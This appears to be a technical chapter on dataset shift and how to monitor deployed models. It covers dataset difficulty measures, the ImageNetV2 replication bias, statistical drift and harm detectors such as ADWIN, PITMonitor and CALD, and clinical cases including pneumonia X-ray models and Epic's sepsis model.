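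| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3,072 | 11–23 | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 99.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 88.6% |

One study tested whether dimension affects learning by using an image generator to make pictures of two breeds of dog, fixing most of the generator's inputs and letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 vary. Networks trained on pictures made with more varying inputs needed more examples to reach the same error. Enlarging the pictures without adding variation made almost no difference. Among real image datasets, those with higher estimated dimension generally needed more examples, with some exceptions when there were few training examples.

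However, the dimension does not account for the labels. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower dimension than CIFAR-10, but the best accuracy on it was six percentage points lower, probably because a model has to distinguish ten times as many classes.

The estimates are also rough. Pope and colleagues added noise with 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which raised its true dimension to at least 2,560, but their estimate was only 136 to 197. They suspect that they had too few images. Other methods gave estimates of 7, 11 and 96 for the original CIFAR-10, and one of them even gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100. An evaluator can probably trust a comparison between datasets, made with one method and equal sample sizes, more than any single estimate.

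The relation between dimension and error also differs between medical and ordinary images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six networks on seven collections of medical scans and X-rays and on four collections of ordinary images, using 500 to 1,750 training images each time. Within each group, the loss on test images generally rose with dimension. But at a similar dimension and the same number of training images, the networks did much worse on medical images.

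They suggest that part of the reason is **label sharpness**, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, it is

K = max |y − y′| / ‖x − x′‖,

or one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times as high for medical images as for ordinary ones. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but only a few of its pixels, whereas a picture of a dog usually differs from a picture of a lorry almost everywhere.

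Their theory combines the two properties in a rule for the loss,

loss ∝ K N^(−1/d),

where N is the number of training images and d is the intrinsic dimension. Under this rule, doubling the training set reduces the loss by about 7% when d is 10, but by only 3% when d is 20. Including label sharpness made the rule fit the results better, though Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other differences between medical and ordinary images could contribute. Since label sharpness depends on the single closest pair, one mislabelled image with a near-duplicate can also determine the result.

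In both studies, the researchers trained networks on the data whose dimension they had measured, so neither study tested what happens to a fixed model when the dimension of its inputs changes. In deployment, a fault could even lower the dimension. If a camera's lens is covered, all its pictures look alike and their dimension falls, but the model cannot give useful answers.

### How difficult the data are for a given model

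In the hospital example, logistic regression fitted in the usual way gives every patient a 50% chance of the side effect, while a small decision tree is right 90% of the time. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that reflects this difference. V stands for a family of models, such as all decision trees or all versions of one language model. **V-usable information** is how much the inputs help the best model in the family predict the labels.

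An evaluator can estimate it by training two models from the family, one that receives the inputs and one that receives nothing and can only learn how common each label is. For each test example, she computes

log₂(p(y with the input) / p(y without the input)),

where p(y) is the probability that a model gives to the correct label y. This is the pointwise V-information of the example, and its average over the test set estimates the V-usable information, in bits.

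In the hospital example, each outcome has a probability of 50% without the input. The decision tree assigns the correct outcome a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten, which scores 0.85 bits, and 10% in the remaining case, which scores −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits. Logistic regression assigns every outcome 50% even with the input, so the dataset contains no usable information for logistic regression models.

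The measure penalises overconfidence more than accuracy does. If a model always gives its answer 99.9% confidence but is right 90% of the time, its estimated usable information is close to zero, because each mistake cancels out about nine correct answers. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found that models' accuracy only loosely followed their usable information on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

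The pointwise scores can also show which examples are difficult. According to *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023), a higher score suggests that an example is easier for the model, relative to a given distribution. Dataset shift can therefore change the scores even if the model's predictions stay the same. If the side effect becomes rare, for example, the probability assigned without the input changes, and so does every patient's score.

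### What an evaluator can compute after release

Most of these measures need labels, so they describe the reference data and cannot assess fresh deployment inputs.

| Measure | Needs labels? | Depends on a chosen model family? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's discriminant ratio | Yes | No |
| Share of points on a class border | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour error, and the Bayes error range | Yes | Uses nearest neighbours |
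| Label sharpness | Yes | No |
| V-usable information | Yes | Yes |
| Intrinsic dimension | No | No |

Using the model's own predictions as labels does not solve the problem, because a model that confuses two diseases can still divide patients into two neat groups, so the classes would appear to overlap little.

The measures can still help before release. If many reference examples lie near a class border, small changes in the inputs could change many of the correct answers, so the evaluator might plan to collect deployment labels sooner. This is only a reason for caution, since the measures do not show whether such changes will occur.

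### ImageNetV2: a similar test set that was harder

ImageNetV2 is the best-known case of a dataset that looked like an earlier one but differed in difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet by following the original procedure. The pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied the original collection, and were uploaded in a similar period. As in the original project, the researchers paid online workers to select the pictures that showed the right object from grids of candidates.

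Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, but they should have lost the most if years of competition had produced models tailored to the original test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had recorded each picture's **selection frequency**, the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. From the same pool of candidates, they built three test sets, each with a different rule for choosing ten pictures per class. They measured an average selection frequency of 71% for the original test set.

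| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one source, but accuracy differs by 14 points between them. This is more than the difference between the best and worst tested models that came after AlexNet, a network from 2012. How easily people recognise the object clearly matters. The result in the first row remained puzzling, because that test set had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original and should have been about as easy.

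Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. In an invented example, workers select easy pictures 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and easy pictures make up 90% of the original test set but only half of the new pool. A picture selected by seven of ten workers then has an 82% chance of being easy if it comes from the original set, but only a 33% chance if it comes from the pool. Matching pictures by score therefore tends to replace an easy picture with a hard one that scored high by chance.

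To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from both test sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the new workers were better paid and needed a good record. The comparison is still fair because the workers did not know which set a picture came from. The earlier data supported the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers per picture, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

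They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 pictures to match the selection frequencies of the original, which is a form of importance weighting. When they used the new measurements without correction, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. With forty workers, each score is still partly due to chance, and a statistical model that allowed for this reduced the fall to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from how the pictures had been selected. The exact split depends on the statistical model, and the remaining 3.6 points could include a real shift, differences between workers, or changes over the years in how people judge pictures.

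ImageNetV2 resembled the original ImageNet in its source, period, classes and even measured difficulty. The difference that mattered most was in how recognisable the objects were, which is not recorded in the pixels and which ten workers per picture could not measure well enough. A distance between the two sets of images, whether small or large, would not have revealed this difference, because it gives no special weight to recognisability.

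A test set can also be harder for models without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set as well, and models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new version. But in a small test on the pictures that were hardest for the models, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

An evaluator who suspects that deployment images are harder than the reference images can ask several people to label a sample of each. If the model's error has risen overall but not among images with the same level of agreement between labellers, the new images are probably harder in a way that people also notice. If it has risen at every level of agreement, something else has changed. Each image needs enough labellers, or the comparison will repeat the mistake in ImageNetV2.

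## How can a monitor tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

A monitor that raises an alarm at every change in the data will often do so when the model's accuracy hasn't fallen. Rabanser and colleagues' tests clearly detected new camera angles in the COIL-100 photographs, although the classifier was as accurate on them as before. A more useful monitor raises an alarm only when the model's error has risen by more than the stated tolerance. Labels from deployment are the best evidence of such a rise, and the only evidence that can reveal concept shift. Monitors with few or no such labels have to rely on predicted labels or the model's own outputs.

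### How many labels a decision takes

If a model is right about 90% of the time, 100 randomly chosen labelled cases give its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 400 cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500.

Deciding whether to raise an alarm can take more labels than these margins suggest. Suppose a model had a 10% error rate before release and its users tolerate a rise of five percentage points. With 100 labels, at least 22 mistakes are needed to conclude, at the 5% level, that the error rate exceeds 15%. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the chance of finding that many is only about 35%. With 400 labels, the threshold is 73 mistakes and the chance of reaching it is about 83%.

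The number of labelled cases needed also depends on how close the model's true error is to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many it takes to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the error is below 10%. If the true error is 5%, it takes 179 cases. Showing this for 50 groups at once, such as 50 kinds of customer request, takes 450 cases per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error in each group is 9% instead, it takes 13,407 cases per group. A rare group may never have that many, so the evaluator may have to merge it with another or accept a looser limit.

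All these figures assume a random sample. If a hospital labels only the scans that its doctors query, the measured error will probably be too high, and it could change just because the doctors query different scans.

### Watching the error rate

ADWIN, a detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, can monitor a model's right and wrong answers as the labels arrive. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, such as an error rate of 10% on the older 3,000 cases and 20% on the newest 1,000, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older results. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing, which allows ADWIN to detect smaller changes.

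ADWIN would detect a swap of the labels "cat" and "dog" soon after the new labels started to arrive. But it tests for any change in the error rate, harmful or not. It also reports improvements, and with a long window it can detect a rise from 10% to 11% that users would tolerate. So after each alarm, the evaluator has to compare the new error rate with what users would tolerate.

Another limitation, described in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), is that ADWIN bounds the chance of a false alarm within one window but not over the monitor's lifetime, because the number of tests keeps growing.

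### Tests that run every day

A test at the 5% level, repeated daily on fresh data from a stable model, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days. The Bonferroni correction needs a fixed number of tests, which a monitor with no end date doesn't have.

A **confidence sequence** lets the evaluator check the results every day and stop whenever she likes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value on one day chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every day, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the monitoring lasts.

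One crude way to build a confidence sequence is to allow a 0.05/(t(t + 1)) chance of a wrong limit on day t, since these chances add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of days. By day 100, the allowed chance is about 0.000005. A lower limit on the model's error must then be 4.4 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.6 for a single test. If the monitor has collected 2,000 labels by then and the error is about 10%, the margin is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.1. Statisticians have since found constructions with smaller margins.

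Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas used confidence sequences in 2022 to build an alarm for harmful shifts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe how it works:

1. The evaluator uses labelled reference data to calculate an upper limit, U, on the model's normal error.
2. As deployment labels arrive, she averages the error over the whole time since release and uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower limit, L, on this average.
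3. She raises an alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If U has a 5% chance of being wrong and the confidence sequence has a 20% chance, the monitor has at most a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This limit holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the data in each period.

Suppose the model makes errors on 9% of 5,000 reference cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound, U, on the true reference error rate by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to this figure, where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05, U is 10.7%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm is raised only when L, the lower bound on the deployment error rate, exceeds 15.7%.

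Averaging the error over the whole time since release delays the alarm after a long stable period. If the error is 9% for 300 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 137 days to exceed 14%. A short period of high error may never raise the average enough to trigger the alarm. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration, and they mention other methods that test the current error instead.

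### Adding cheap predicted labels

Zhang and colleagues' own method, **prediction-powered risk monitoring**, reduces the number of true labels needed. A second model labels all the cases cheaply, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. In an invented example, a large language model checks 10,000 answers from a customer-service model and marks 12% as wrong. People check another 200 answers and find 30 mistakes, or 15%, while the large model marks only 22 of these 200 as wrong, or 11%. The corrected estimate is

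12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the predicted labels are. Good predicted labels also make the estimate more precise. If the large model missed ten of the 30 mistakes and wrongly marked two good answers as mistakes, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points. With the 200 true labels alone it would be 2.5 points, and getting it down to 1.7 would take about 420 true labels. Bad predicted labels can add noise, so the method weights predicted labels by how useful they have recently been.

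Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for small photographs, gradually adding noise to the images. Each step supplied one image with its true label and 15 images labelled by a larger network. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test.

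In a second test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after 200 steps. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarms came at about step 500 with predicted labels and step 530 without them. The alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model tested and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

In the photograph test, predicted labels shortened the delay modestly, by about 40 steps out of 200, and the classifier still processed more than 2,500 images between passing the limit and the alarm. Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their tests, and a hospital that accepted only 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

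### Monitoring calibration

A model's confidence can become unreliable even if its accuracy stays the same. Farran's **PITMonitor** detects such changes using the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a model gave a 70% chance of a hospital stay of five days or less, and the patient stayed five days, the PIT is 0.7. A calibrated model's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model's PITs cluster near 0 and 1 because extreme outcomes happen more often than it predicted.

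PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of probability integral transforms (PITs) has changed, so a model that was always overconfident causes no alarm. It ranks each new PIT among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new PIT is equally likely to take any rank.

The test works like a series of bets against all ranks being equally likely. Suppose the monitor divides the ranks into four equal bins and 40% of recent ranks fell in the top one. It then bets 40% of its stake on that bin, and if the next rank falls there, the stake is multiplied by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. PITMonitor raises an alarm when the stake has grown twentyfold. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 5%. Since the time of the change is unknown, the monitor splits its initial stake among bets that start at every possible time, with smaller shares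 for later starts.

Farran compared PITMonitor with ADWIN and six other detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 examples before the change and 2,500 after it. The table gives the average number of examples between the change and the alarm.

| Type of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
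| Sudden, affecting a small region that expands twice | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. ADWIN raised false alarms in only 0.9%, detected the change in 99.1%, and was faster every time. Farran notes that ADWIN's false-alarm rate applies only to a period of 2,500 examples, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long the monitor runs. The test was too short to show how useful that guarantee is.

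Farran also lists several limits. PITMonitor is slow to detect a change that starts in a small region, and it can miss brief changes. It can also miss a change after a long stable period, partly because the older data dominate its bets. Its guarantee assumes that the PITs are independent and keep the same distribution while the model is stable, so ordinary variation over time could cause more false alarms. It also raises alarms when calibration improves, so someone has to check the PITs after an alarm to see which way they moved.

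A calibration monitor can miss a rise in error too. In the clinic example, a change in referrals raised the model's error but left its confidence scores correct. PITMonitor also needs the true outcome of every case it uses, so it can't give a warning before the labels arrive.

### Alarms without deployment labels

Without deployment labels, a monitor has to infer harm from how the model behaves on the new inputs. **Detectron**, which Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan published in 2023, trains a small group of models, like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, to agree with the deployed model on reference data and disagree with it on the new data. When the new inputs resemble the reference data, these models can seldom disagree with the deployed model, because they have learned to agree with it on similar inputs. If they disagree unusually often on the new batch, Detectron reports a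 harmful shift.

In effect, Detectron classifies a shift as harmful if the reference data no longer determine what the answers should be. This is a reason to distrust the model's answers, but they may still be right, as with the new views of the COIL-100 objects.

***Suitability Filter*** (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmful shift as one that lowers accuracy by more than a margin the user chooses. It trains a simple classifier on labelled reference data to predict whether each of the model's answers is right, using the model's confidence and other features of its output. It then averages these predictions over the test data and over the user's data, and compares the two averages.

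The filter's null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data provide enough evidence to reject this hypothesis. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which could mean that the model is failing or just that the sample is too small. Most other monitors raise no alarm when the sample is too small, and a user can easily mistake this for a sign that the model is still accurate.

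Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three points. It approved more than 80% of datasets on which accuracy was more than three points higher than on the test data, and all of those on which it was more than six points higher. For smaller improvements, the result was often inconclusive. A margin of three points would presumably lower these thresholds by three points, so the filter would approve most datasets on which accuracy was no lower than on the test data.

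The limit on wrong approvals holds only if the predictions of correctness are calibrated on the user's data, and checking this requires labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest occasionally labelling a small sample to correct the margin. For example, if the predictions overestimate accuracy by one point on the test data and by four points on the user's data, a margin of five points should become two. They did not make this correction in their main experiments. They designed the filter for covariate shift and state that it does not address label shift.

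*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of disagreement to tabular foundation models. Developers train these models on millions of synthetic tables. Given some labelled rows, a model then predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Detectron is impractical for such models because it requires retraining copies of them.

**CALD** briefly retrains only the last part of the network to give the right answers for a small set of labelled reference examples while contradicting the model's original answers for the new batch. These two aims conflict more on a familiar batch than on an unfamiliar one, so the loss on the reference examples stays higher for familiar batches. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is below the lowest 5% of values from earlier runs on familiar batches.

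Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. They based this limit on the sampling error in their accuracy figures, not on how large a drop a user could tolerate. The next table shows how often CALD raised no alarm on the seven shifts they counted as harmless.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Silent with TabPFN | Silent with TabICL |
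|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 92% | 87% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 0% | 76% |
| Income by state | −3.1 | 98% | 42% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 2% | 0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | −4.5 | 27% | 97% |

Some of these alarms may have been justified, since a bank might want to know that its model had lost 4.4 points of accuracy. The alarms on the diabetes data are harder to defend, because the model had improved.

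Averages over the datasets, calculated from Nguyen and colleagues' results, allow a comparison with simpler monitors.

| Monitor | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| The model's highest probability | 45% | 95% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |

MMD detected harmful shifts mainly because it raised an alarm at almost everything. CALD with TabICL did slightly better than using the model's highest probability, but with TabPFN it missed many harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues say that CALD had the best balance of all the methods they tested, but acknowledge that it can raise false alarms.

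CALD is also guaranteed to raise an alarm on at most about 7% of batches when the data have not changed. The guarantee doesn't limit alarms on harmless shifts. It doesn't cover the results in the tables either, because Nguyen and colleagues used data with known shifts to choose how fast to retrain the network. With a fixed setting, which the guarantee does cover, CALD detected shifts about as well on average.

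They also tried adding a condition that the model's confidence must have fallen before the monitor raises an alarm. With TabPFN and the fixed setting, the monitor then stayed silent on 83% of harmless shifts, up from 50%, and detected 77% of harmful ones, down from 80%. The extra condition would suppress correct alarms for a model that stays confident while it fails.

None of this helps with concept shift. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues reassigned the labels in ten datasets without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but in nine of the datasets CALD distinguished changed batches hardly any better than unchanged ones. In the tenth, their sampling had also slightly changed the inputs. They conclude that no monitor without labels could detect such a shift. When they changed only how common each label was, accuracy barely changed, yet CALD clearly detected the shift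 in seven of the ten datasets.

### Selective prediction on CLINC

A selective predictor can limit the damage from a shift by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold and passing the other cases to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. Priye and colleagues set a precision target of 90% and tested how well such a predictor can recover from a shift on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant.

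One set of tests increased the share of requests outside the assistant's scope, which is a label shift. Another turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests, which is a concept shift.

| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
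| 5% concept shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | New labels | – | 0% |

With the old threshold, precision fell to 75.3% when 30% of requests were out of scope. Reweighting the reference data restored precision, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the reweighting used estimated frequencies, the assistant answered more requests but missed the precision target. Reweighting can't help with the concept shift, because the inputs have not changed and every weight is 1. New labels restored precision after the smaller concept shift, but the assistant again answered only about half of the requests. After the larger concept shift, no threshold met the precision target, so the assistant stopped answering.

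These repairs depend on someone noticing the shift. Priye and colleagues also simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time, with a Bonferroni correction. Within 2,000 probes, the monitor detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. They conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect requests the model has already answered. At that labelling rate, a service has to handle 8,000 requests to collect the 400 labels needed to measure an accuracy near 90% to within three points.

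## What has dataset shift done to models used in hospitals?

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and record-keeping, and all of these change over time. Several research groups have measured how well particular models performed under these conditions, so we can ask whether measuring the distance between the datasets would have given a useful warning of poor performance.

Most of these studies report the **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are ill, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged, even though the share of alerts that are correct may change a lot.

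### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai, or both, then tested the networks on new images from these two systems and from a third, in Indiana.

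They also trained a network to recognise which hospital system an image came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Such a network is a domain classifier, and its accuracy implies a proxy A-distance of about 1.998 between NIH and Mount Sinai, out of a maximum of 2. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side made the task easy, but the network could also do it without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

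The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two models each trained on a single system lost 0.055 and 0.085 on each other's images. They lost less in Indiana, and those losses could be due to chance because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The domain classifier would have given a distance close to the maximum in every case, so it could not have predicted which losses would be larger.

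The model trained on both systems did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than on NIH images alone (0.733) or Mount Sinai images alone (0.805). Its AUC of 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set makes its drop in Indiana look like the largest, but that figure was misleadingly high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

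To test whether networks exploit this difference, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures have an uncertainty of about ±0.09, but the pattern fits a model that learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The hospitals' images were presumably just as easy to tell apart in both training sets, so the distance would not have shown whether a model relied on the hospital.

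Part of the loss between hospitals may also come from the labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two systems used stricter labels. The same image could therefore be labelled differently at different hospitals, which is concept shift. The patients differed too. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for patients too unstable to move, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues didn't have enough detail about the patients to separate these causes.

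Even a model built for one hospital can learn to predict pneumonia partly from the department where an X-ray was taken. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department. If the hospital swapped the scanners, a model that relied on the scanner differences would raise its scores for emergency patients instead of inpatients.

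### The Epic sepsis model: shift, definition or a poor model?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

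In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

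The new hospital is an obvious possible reason for the model's lower accuracy, but Wong and colleagues also measured a different outcome from Epic. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan study used clinical criteria instead. Karandeep Singh, one of its authors, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. A metric that measures only the distance between inputs cannot detect such a change of definition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

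Which scores are counted matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

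The model, hospital and patients are the same in every row, so any distance from Epic's training data would be the same too. The AUC still ranges from well above Epic's own figures to slightly worse than chance. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order antibiotics and blood tests. The model uses such orders as inputs, so a high score may only reflect what the doctor already suspects. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model also had less information earlier in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model.

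The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures can therefore be explained without dataset shift, though shift may have contributed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison across nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. This comparison alone doesn't show whether such patients differed from those in the training data or whether sepsis was simply harder to predict in them.

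The best evidence that the model itself was weak comes from a comparison with its successor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Both versions scored the same patients under the same definition of sepsis, so a harder population or a different definition can't explain the gap.

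However, each health system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reducing the mismatch between training and deployment data, and the study couldn't test the new version without this adjustment. Results still varied by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025.

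A model's performance can also decline over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of these later patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case than before and raised seven more false alarms. A hospital that tracked only missed cases might not have noticed the decline.

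### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts to dataset shift, writing that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now be a sign of COVID-19, so the correct prediction for the same record had changed. One of them chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts, but their letter gives no figures for the model's accuracy before or after the shift.

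Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

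With "alert" and "no alert" as the two bins, the PSI for this change is 0.10, which just reaches the lowest conventional limit. A statistical test on several thousand patients would have detected the change easily. The hospitals could not have learned from either result whether the alerts were wrong. Even if all the missing patients had been patients without alerts, their absence would have raised the share with alerts only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase must have had another cause, but the extra alerts were not necessarily wrong, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and some may have had sepsis.

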